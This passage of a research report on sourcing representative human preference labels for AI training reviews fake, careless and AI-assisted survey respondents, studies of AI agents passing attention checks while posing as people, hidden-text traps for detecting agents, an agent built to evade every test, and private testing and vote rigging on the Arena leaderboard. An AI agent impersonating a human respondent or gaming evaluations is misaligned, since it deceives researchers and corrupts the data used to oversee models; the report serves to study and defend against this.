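| Gold questions with one broken answer | 5 | Find people who aren't reading |
| Repeats with the answers in reverse order | 3 | Measure how stable preferences are on each topic |

Checks make up 8 of the 58 tasks, about 14%. At $1 to $10 per label, the 80,000 extra tasks would cost $80,000 to $800,000.

Each person would work in two sessions at least three days apart, with the repeats in the second. The form would show one question per screen, with buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge" and no AI suggestions. Half of the panel, chosen at random, would see "Which answer is better?" and the other half would see "Which answer would you rather receive?" This would test the effect of wording without adding tasks.

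The source would flag annotators who miss at least two of the five gold questions. This would catch at least 81% of random clickers and about 2% of attentive annotators, assuming attentive annotators miss one gold question in twenty. Flagged annotators would answer five more gold questions, and the source would remove only those who again miss at least two. This would remove about two-thirds of random clickers but only about 5 in 10,000 attentive annotators.

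The source would not remove annotators for disagreeing with others or changing their minds. The 30,000 repeated comparisons would show how stable preferences are on each topic. If a fifth of them are political, the source could estimate how often annotators repeat their answers on political comparisons to within about 1 percentage point. It would publish that rate next to the labels, so that developers could give less weight to topics on which people's answers are close to random.

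## Field evidence on fake, careless and AI-assisted respondents

Gold questions and repeats test how an annotator answers, but they don't show who the annotator is. The annotator may have lied about living in the United States, or may paste every comparison into a chatbot. At least four different problems can cause a bad label.

| Problem | Who answers | Effect on preference labels |
|---|---|---|
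| Carelessness | A real annotator who barely reads | Mostly noise, with a tilt toward whatever appears first |
| Imposture | A real person who lies about their country or age, or runs several accounts | Opinions from outside the population, with the wrong weights |
| AI assistance | A real annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better | The chatbot's taste, recorded as a person's |
| Autonomous agents | Software that fills in the form by itself | The same, but one operator can run many accounts |

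The cause of bad responses matters because some causes add noise and others add bias. If the public splits evenly between answers A and B, but 10% of annotators ask the same chatbot and it always picks A, then A gets 55% of the responses.

Even specialists confuse the causes of bad data. In 2022 two psychologists concluded that humans had given fewer than 3% of the responses they collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Critics objected that the psychologists had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated failed attention checks as proof of a bot, though people often fail such checks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In studies between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, and his team traced bad data to people rather than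 bots. They showed users of accounts with a record of bad data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal. The users gave the Indian name in 96% of cases. Video interviews confirmed that real people were using the accounts, and the team found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk identities for sale.

### Pew's test of three screens

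The largest recent test of ways to remove such people is by Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace in November 2024, just after the presidential election. Mercer calls respondents "bogus" if they make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward, which covers both the careless and the impostors. The study compared three screens:

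- Trap questions asked about things that are almost certainly untrue of everyone, such as using a made-up social network called Fizzypress. One in ten respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station.
- A commercial prescreening system, CloudResearch's Sentry, asked a few questions before the survey and checked each person's device and location.
- Voter-file matching asked for a name and address and kept only people whom Pew could find in a national database of registered voters.

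| | No screen | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a written answer that was irrelevant, gibberish or probably AI | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average advantage of the option shown first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

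The last row is the fairest comparison because none of the screens is based on the order of options. The trap questions are yes-or-no questions, so anyone who says yes to everything fails them automatically, and the prescreening system checks for both yea-saying and poor written answers. In the last row, the trap questions did slightly better than the commercial system while removing far fewer people.

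Voter-file matching made the data worse because it disproportionately removed genuine respondents. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address. Of those who agreed, 12% said yes to nearly everything in the survey, compared with 3% of those who refused. Honest respondents seem to be warier of giving their address than people who are only there for the money. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, though perhaps not their own.

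Screening out bogus respondents made the study's estimate of the presidential vote less accurate. The unscreened sample showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied, when Trump had won by about 2 points. Every screen produced a Harris lead, of between 3 and 7 points. The genuine respondents leaned toward Harris, and bogus respondents had partly hidden this by claiming to have voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to nearly everything mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, so Mercer suspects that bogus respondents simply name the winner. In a public source that recruited volunteers, fake accounts could therefore switch the party they claim to support after an election.

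Bogus respondents also tend to claim to be young or Hispanic. The share flagged by the trap questions was 22 percentage points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among white respondents. If a panel has too few young or Hispanic members, weighting would count the bogus respondents in that group more heavily.

The order effect is the easiest to handle in preference labels. If the source shuffles the order of the answers, people who always choose the first one will split their clicks evenly between A and B. Those clicks, like the random clicks of indifferent annotators, weaken a preference without reversing it.

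### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Trap questions don't catch a careful person who gets the judgment from AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of this may have been innocent, but one answer included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The paper also cites research in which up to 24% of online workers used AI after the researchers had asked them not to. In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third admitted using AI to help with open-ended questions, though fewer than 10% did so very often.

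These figures all concern written answers. Cheating may be rarer when annotators compare two short poems, because choosing one is quicker than asking a chatbot. But comparing two long explanations of tax law takes several minutes, so annotators may be more tempted to use a chatbot, and a click leaves no text to check for signs of AI use. If 24% of annotators copied chatbots that all chose response A, and the rest were evenly split, A would get 62% of the votes.

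Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste both reduce AI use somewhat, according to Rilla and colleagues. Neither prevents someone from photographing the screen. The source could reduce AI use further by keeping sessions short and telling annotators why it needs their own opinions, since people have less reason to delegate a task they don't find tedious or pointless.

### The dispute over autonomous agents

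In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Sean Westwood (2025) tested whether software could pass for a survey respondent without human help. The program combined OpenAI's o4-mini model with an invented persona, such as an 88-year-old grandmother, and a memory of its earlier answers. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, so Pew's trap questions would probably miss it too. It declined 97.7% of the time when given tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution.

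Adding one sentence to the program's instructions was enough to slant its answers politically. When Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China, it named China as America's main military rival 12% of the time, down from 86%. When it was instructed to favor one political party, its persona still reported its original party affiliation, so weighting a panel by party would not correct or reveal the manipulation.

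Westwood also built a front end that imitates mouse movements and typing errors, but generated the answers in the main experiments without it to save time. The 99.8% figure is evidence that a language model can answer the questions well, but not that an agent can open an account, receive invitations and keep getting paid. Westwood acknowledged that agents probably don't dominate survey panels and that nobody knew how common they were.

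Westwood and Samuel Frederick followed this in 2026 with a letter on AI contamination, which they called "real and substantial" in the title. They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. Those signals can catch both a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer and a program that works alone, so they can't by themselves distinguish the two.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood mixes up three things: people who use AI for help, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate in a managed panel with no human involved. Passing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a panel, where the company can compare an account's answers, devices and behavior over months. They also criticize the letter for not publishing its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. Their complaint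 that Westwood withheld the code for the 2025 paper is only partly right. Westwood released the code that generates answers but kept back the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse. Without those scripts, critics can't check whether the agent can submit answers undetected, which is what the two sides disagree about.

One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which loses business if researchers stop trusting online panels, and Rothschild has advised the company. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, awarded it a prize in April 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), and rejected the reply the next month. Neither decision settles the factual question, and the reply's distinction between one survey and a panel is sound despite the ties to Prolific.

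Inferring that AI agents took part in a study from odd data is risky. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that unusual reaction times in one of their Prolific datasets might have come from bots. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual reaction times don't imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but they maintained their general warning.

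### How many agents are there?

The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 possible tests on AI agents and on 211 people they watched take the survey in person. Five tests flagged many agents and almost no people. The most effective checked for typing that was too fast or too uniform. Others hid instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people can't see. The researchers then gave the same survey to people on seven platforms.

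| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These rates don't measure how many respondents were agents, because someone at home who looks up an answer and pastes it in can also fail, while the people tested in person had a researcher nearby. The samples are also small. In the Prolific sample, 6% is 12 people, and the failure rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate.

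Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found far fewer AI agents than Zhang and colleagues did. They recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and flagged 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk but no more than 1% elsewhere. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of AI. The flagged accounts also gave poor answers, whereas real chatbots outperformed humans on the same survey, so Gordon suspects the accounts were run by older kinds of scripts. However, Gordon works for Prolific and co-wrote the reply to Westwood, and Prolific paid for the study and made the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector correctly sorted all 249 test surveys, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify this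 because Prolific hasn't let them use it. Zhang and colleagues' estimates deserve more weight because they published their tests and measured how often real people fail them. In both studies, Mechanical Turk was by far the worst platform, and Amazon stopped accepting new customers for it at the end of July 2026.

Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that would escape detection. Their tests caught all six agents whose builders hadn't seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose builder knew every test and could practice on the survey, but that agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, or about $46 for each hour a human would need. Using it to cheat a source that paid annotators $14 an hour would lose money until its cost fell by about two-thirds. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find the protection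 this cost gives weak because agents have been getting cheaper so quickly. It also wouldn't deter an attacker with a political motive. If the example source's 58 tasks take two hours, running 500 undetected accounts would cost about $46,000, which is little for a government, so the main obstacle would be getting the accounts.

In the decisive test of that obstacle, independent researchers would try to enroll agents in several managed panels, with permission from each company's management but no warning to its fraud team. Over about six months, they would record how many accounts got in, how long each lasted, what it cost to run and what share of the data it supplied. Rothschild and colleagues ask for much the same evidence. If most of the accounts survived, Westwood's alarm would be justified for such panels. If the companies removed nearly all of them, the threat would be mainly to open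 survey links. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* shows how exposed those links are. It reports that an Australian survey collected 32 responses in three weeks, then reached 2,334 in the fourth, and that the researchers suspected AI had written most of them.

### Inside AI training itself

Most of this evidence concerns surveys, but some people who train AI behave the same way. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and anonymous interviews with three contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI. Another contractor admitted using AI and supplied what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

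One document tells contractors who review others' work not to use AI detectors because "They are not reliable." Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell suspects what raised suspicion. This secrecy makes detection harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for an innocent person who writes stiffly to contest an accusation. A public source that removed people on such grounds would need to let them appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

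Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and claimed to have sabotaged some of the training by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

Anonymous testimony like this can show that something happens, especially when other evidence supports it. The documents confirm that the rule against AI exists, and Mercor, the company that employed two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. The interviews can't show how common the behavior is, because contractors who talk to a journalist may be unhappier than most, and counts of dismissals miss those who cheat without being caught. The claim of sabotage is the weakest part of the report because it rests on one person's word. An auditor with access to that person's labels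 could check it, since someone who always picks the worse answer would fail nearly every gold question. Someone who lied only on political topics would pass them all, although random assignment limits the damage a few such people can do.

### What it costs to know who is answering

Recruitment by post removes most of the profit from fraud. In a hypothetical example from Pew Research Center, someone runs five AI accounts on opt-in platforms, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, and earns $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, where each person has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month for an average of $11 each, the same person would earn at most $22 a month. Pew has an interest in this argument because it runs such a panel, but its data on carelessness support the argument. In its 2023 comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to nearly everything, against 1% to 2%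 on the random panels. However, postal recruitment would cost the example source between $600,000 and $1.5 million, on the estimates given earlier, and it can't stop a genuine panelist from asking a chatbot for help.

Identity checks look like a cheaper defense. CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie for its Connect panel, and Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes his company's verification as "bank-grade". Verasight checks phone numbers, public records and whether people keep answering from the place where they registered. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that nobody has independently tested such defenses against determined attackers. The three panels had the lowest failure rates in Zhang and colleagues' study, but Connect's was still 10.8%. An ID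 check proves who opened an account, but another person or an AI may later use that account to supply the labels.

The larger problem with biometric checks is that they reduce participation. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that the people most likely to refuse them include undocumented workers and political minorities, whose views a representative source particularly needs. Suppose 52% of the public prefers answer A, and a compulsory ID scan drives away a fifth of the panel, of whom only 40% prefer A. The remaining members would put A at 55%, an error of 3 points. Without the scan, fakes who made up 5% of the accounts and always chose A would push the figure to 54.4%, a smaller error of 2.4 points.

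A source that recruits by post can avoid much of this trade-off because it already has each household's address. It could mail a single-use code and send payment to that address, without asking for a passport or a photograph. This links each account to a household at little extra cost, though the source still can't tell which adult is answering.

Long-lived accounts give further protection because an impostor has to stay consistent for months. Gordon and colleagues found that panels run directly by one company also cost less than marketplaces once poor responses were discarded. But long-term members can become professional survey-takers. In the Stanford survey, 40% of participants had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. The example source asks for only two sessions, so it could keep accounts for several years without anyone taking part for a living. It would have to store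 each person's past answers, which are sensitive when many of them concern politics.

In-person interviews give the most certainty, at the highest price per label, but people may change their answers on subjects such as immigration to please the interviewer. Instead of supervising all labeling, the source could supervise a sample to measure how much supervision changes the labels. It would invite 500 randomly chosen annotators to do their comparisons on a video call, where someone would check that they answered unaided but couldn't see their choices. At $100 a session, this would cost $50,000. Under the earlier assumptions about how similar one person's labels are, it would measure the difference in how often supervised and unsupervised annotators choose, for example, the longer answer, to within about 1.2 percentage points. Some people would refuse the call, so the source would also have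 to compare the earlier labels of those who refused and those who accepted.

Some of the tests for agents can be adapted to feedback given by clicking. The source could ask annotators to type a sentence explaining their choice on two or three comparisons, which would give the typing test something to measure. It could also add hidden text to a gold question, with an instruction to choose a particular answer, but it would have to exempt annotators who use screen readers, which may read the text aloud. Zhang and colleagues advise varying the tests, because the agent that escaped detection did so by knowing them in advance. To let outsiders check its work, the source could publish each set of tests after retiring it.

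### Simulated respondents

Because it is hard to be sure that people are answering, a source might consider simulating them openly, which could also save money. AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* cites one provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 real people. Researchers build "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's profile and asking it to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a project that did this for more than 2,000 people. The twins matched people's answers to new questions 72% of the time, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But the paper cautions that such results come from a narrow set of surveys that the models may have seen in training.

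In Pew's test, the twins estimated public opinion poorly. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Aaron Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. These errors are among the worst possible for a public source, whose main purpose is to record how people divide on contested questions. A simulated panel would make the divisions look sharper than they are and erase some minority opinions altogether.

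Simulating more people barely helps, because the digital twins share the faults of the model behind them. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that the twins' answers came within about 2 points of real polls on familiar questions such as presidential approval, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight, which published the study, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result, but Pew's results support the same conclusion. Comparing new AI answers is more like answering the unfamiliar questions than questions about presidential approval, and developers can already buy an AI model's opinion of those answers for less than a cent.

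Before real annotators start, a source could still run a new form on a few hundred simulated ones to find broken buttons or prompts that make no sense without context, then delete their answers.

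## What existing shared preference datasets show

No public source yet has all the safeguards described so far. But several groups have published preference data, or something close to it, and each had to decide whom to ask, what to pay them and how much to disclose. Their choices show which safeguards are practical and which people keep leaving out.

### Six attempts

The most ambitious academic effort is PRISM, collected over one month in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues). For PRISM, 1,500 people filled in a long survey about themselves. About 1,400 of them then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models and rated the answers on a slider. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, which has 40,476 comparisons on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. Meta's Community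 Alignment is larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

The other three rely on unpaid contributors. For OpenAssistant, released in April 2023, volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations and ranked the answers. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) introduced ShareLM, a browser plugin for donating chats. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

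| | Who gave feedback | Recruitment | People per comparison | What outsiders get | Who paid | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries | Prolific, £9 an hour, with quotas for the UK and US | 1 | Every rating, linked to an anonymous profile | Grants from Meta, Microsoft and others | Academic research |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions | Two data vendors | 3 to 5, of whom 3 count | Filtered labels and the annotators' instructions | NVIDIA | Training reward models |
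| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Self-selected | Several, merged into one ranking | All data, under an open license | Contributors unpaid | Training open models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | A labeling platform, $28 to $90 an hour | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Individual labels, many with reasons | Meta | Academic research |
| ShareLM | Plugin users, plus people in older datasets | Self-selected | 1 | Conversations, with optional age, gender and country | Contributors unpaid | Academic research |
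| Arena | Anyone who visits | Self-selected, in return for free use of the models | 1 | Some of the votes and prompts | Investors and AI developers | Ranking models |

### Who gave the labels

None of the six datasets used a random sample. PRISM's British and American samples are "census-representative" only in that Prolific filled quotas for age, ethnicity and gender, and Kirk and colleagues still found some skew when they compared the finished samples with recent census data. PRISM as a whole leans white, Western and educated. Community Alignment has a subset of 2,215 people balanced on the same three traits, which its paper avoids calling representative. Neither project balanced its annotators by education or politics. A similar failure to balance by education contributed to the Facebook survey's large error on vaccination.

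Good data of this kind need not cost much. At £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, PRISM's 1,500 participants would have earned about £16,000 in total, less than the postage for a random panel of the same size. PRISM also had support from companies with an interest in the results, including some whose models the participants rated. *Introducing PRISM*, a post by MLCommons, the industry consortium that hosted the conversations, lists support from Meta and Microsoft and free credits or access from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere, among others. There is no obvious sign of favoritism, since GPT-4 ranked below a small open model called Zephyr-7B, and anyone can check the ranking because every rating is public.

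HelpSteer3 required its science annotators to have a relevant degree and its coding annotators to have work experience in software. For questions of fact, such annotators are better than a cross-section of the public. But their verdicts differed between vendors, which is a risk for any source that recruits through several firms. Annotators hired by Scale AI usually said that one answer was clearly better, while those hired by Translated gave many more verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to be more decisive, but the vendors also worked on different prompts, so the cause is uncertain. A public source could settle such questions by giving each firm's annotators some of the same comparisons.

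### How disagreement disappears

In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts and nobody else rated the same answers, so it is hard to tell whether two people disagree or just saw different prompts and answers. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for near-identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people had all asked some version of "Does God exist?" They found that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

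People who judge answers to their own prompts may also reward the model for agreeing with opinions they revealed in those prompts. Lambert mentions that, for this reason, researchers are still asking whether different people should write the prompts and judge the answers. The same person does both in PRISM, Arena and most of Community Alignment's conversations.

Community Alignment's advance is that at least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, and their individual labels are public. HelpSteer3 and its predecessor had already used three to five annotators per comparison, although Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several people answer the same prompt. If ten people are chosen at random, there is a 35% chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, compared with 59% for five people.

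HelpSteer3's overlapping annotations are much less informative about disagreement because NVIDIA filtered out scores that disagreed. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the rest. If those three still differed by more than two points, it dropped the comparison. The remaining scores have an agreement statistic of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

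This filter would produce high agreement even if nobody read the answers. Suppose every annotator flips a coin to choose a score of −2 or 2. Among five scores, at least three must be identical, and the filter keeps those three. With three or four scores, the filter keeps the comparison only if three of them match. The published agreement would be a perfect 1. Real annotators don't score at random, and NVIDIA used this data to train reward models that set records on two standard tests, so the labels clearly contain good information. But the 0.89 is weak evidence of how often people agreed before the filtering. If a question about immigration split five annotators three to two, the dataset could show three people in complete agreement.

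### When every answer has the same outlook

A dataset can also hide disagreement by offering too narrow a range of answers. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries, with samples matched to each population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which differed in the values they expressed, such as faith and tradition or reason and social change. In every country, people's choices varied widely.

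AI models' answers varied far less. In English, all 21 models' answers leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values just 15% of the time, so an annotator who would have preferred such an answer usually couldn't choose one.

A single instruction asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. To test whether this mattered for training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the answer to each of PRISM's prompts that better expressed a given value. Models trained on its choices among PRISM's original answers barely moved toward that value, while those trained on its choices among the more varied answers beat the untrained model 70% to 90%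 of the time. Because an AI supplied the labels, the experiment shows what a model can learn from these answers, but not what it would have learned from people's choices.

*PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset, cites this work as showing that PRISM lacks "value diversity". The finding is narrower, because the lack of diversity was in the models' answers, not in the people. It still means that drawing answers from many companies' models, as suggested earlier, isn't enough for a public source, since one model told to vary its answers did better than 21 models together.

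However, varied answers are less like what a developer's model would normally write, so they are less useful for correcting that model's tendencies. Which values count as diverse also depends on the model that writes the answers. Community Alignment makes a sensible compromise by including three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one in the first turn of each conversation.

### Arena: many votes, unequal access

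Arena comes closest to the scale and permanence a public source would need, but it is also the best example of what can go wrong when developers depend on a shared source. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, but their main factual finding is not in dispute. Companies could privately test several versions of an unreleased model and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

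Meta's highly ranked entry was also a special version. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

Private testing inflates scores even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck and the company can publish the highest. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If a company tested 27 identical versions with that margin, the highest score would on average be about 21 points too high. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a lead of 21 points means winning about 53% of the time. This small difference in quality can move a model up several places when many models have similar scores.

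LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores for the same model were within the margin of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because picking the best score takes advantage of that error. LMArena's reply about the size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mentions a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and elsewhere about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena points out that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own estimate is a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

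The other main complaint is about who receives the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%. On a given day, a leading company's model could appear in as many as 34% of the votes, compared with 3% for a small company's. Developers that run their own models on the site see every prompt sent to them. Those whose models run elsewhere may have to request the data and get only a fifth of it. The site replied that open models account for 40.9% of the votes, not 8.8%. The two sides are closer than these figures suggest, because the paper counts fully open models separately and its two categories of open model add up to 38.6%.

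This access could help a company do well on the site. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The test's rankings closely match Arena's, but the same training might not raise a model's score with human voters by as much.

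LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is reasonable for a website that has to attract people, but a source that pays its annotators doesn't need to do it. LMArena also promised to mark retired models and to label a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions at once, but it did not agree to publish every private result. Willison was disappointed that its early replies did not address this, because hidden results encourage companies to game the ranking and deprive everyone else of useful information. A public source could avoid this problem by publishing everything after a delay, as suggested earlier.

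Open voting is also easy to rig on a small scale. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 votes against equally good opponents. About 180 extra wins would raise its score by 20 points. If the model appears in a tenth of the votes, an attacker would have to view about 1,800 pairs of answers to cast those 180 votes. The site hides the models' names, but Singh and colleagues automatically collected about 5,800 votes' worth of data, including the models' answers to questions about their identity. An attacker could ask the same questions or learn to recognize a model's style. Random assignment with limits on skipping, as proposed earlier, prevents both methods, while discarding votes from conversations in which a model names itself would stop only the first.

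Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company with venture capital investors. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), published in October, reports that the latest investment valued it at $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, and earlier investors include Andreessen Horowitz. The revenue comes from a paid evaluation service, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard. The company now earns money from the industry it ranks, while unpaid visitors supply the votes that make the ranking valuable, though this doesn't show that anyone can buy a better rank.

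### Does a representative panel change the model?

PRISM offers some evidence that the choice of annotators matters. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models separately for different groups and found large shifts. One model dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and another gained seven among those from Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since even random samples of 100 participants produced noisy rankings.

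They also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Larger groups generally chose better, and all-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Unexpectedly, the model chosen by a hundred white Americans suited the whole American sample slightly better on average than the one chosen by a representative group of a hundred Americans, but it suited non-white participants worse. Even the most popular model was the favorite only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

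Choosing among finished models is not the same as training one. The most direct test of training is by Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lottery, as organizers do for citizens' assemblies. From PRISM's participants, they drew a panel of 145 people that roughly matched American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Their lottery considers all the panels that meet the quotas and makes the smallest chance that any person has of being picked as large as possible. They then trained the same small Llama model with DPO in four ways:

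| Training data | People | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of being picked | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| The panel of 145 | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 scored the models using 75 principles for AI behavior that a separate group of about 1,000 Americans had helped write. It turned each principle into 40 questions and ranked the models' answers. The model trained on the panel's data beat the one trained on everyone's data 61.8% of the time. The weighted version beat the model trained on everyone's data only 52.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The order was the same for two smaller models.

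Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the public's values. The 52% result supports this, though the effect is tiny. The larger gain is hard to attribute to representativeness. They prove that the weighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so if matching the population were the whole explanation, the two methods should have done about equally well. Instead, the models' ranking follows the last column of the table, because every model received the same number of training steps and those with less data saw it more often. As a partial check, the researchers stopped training early for the two small groups. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank by roughly a tenth. A more convincing comparison would train on many random groups of 145 people for the same number of steps.

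They also trained on only one panel. Their margins of error account for which questions were chosen but not for which people were, and PRISM's noisy rankings suggest that a different selection of people could have changed the results considerably. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from PRISM's US study. The others were matched to the US population only on traits such as age and religion, and a British Christian in her forties probably has different views on guns from an American one.

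The AI judge is another weakness. GPT-5.2 ranked each set of answers five times and was fairly consistent, but no person compared the models' answers to check its rankings. If GPT-5.2 interprets a principle such as fairness differently from most people, all 15,000 rankings share that bias. A few hundred randomly recruited Americans could rank a sample of the answers at modest cost. Until someone tries this, the benefit of representative preference labels is reasonable to expect but has not been well demonstrated.

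### Principles in place of labels

The 75 principles come from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that asked the public for rules rather than preference labels. Sana and colleagues report that about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The example source would collect 500,000 labels, 13 times as many judgments. That is too many for anyone to review, whereas anyone can read the 75 principles in a few minutes and object to one of them.

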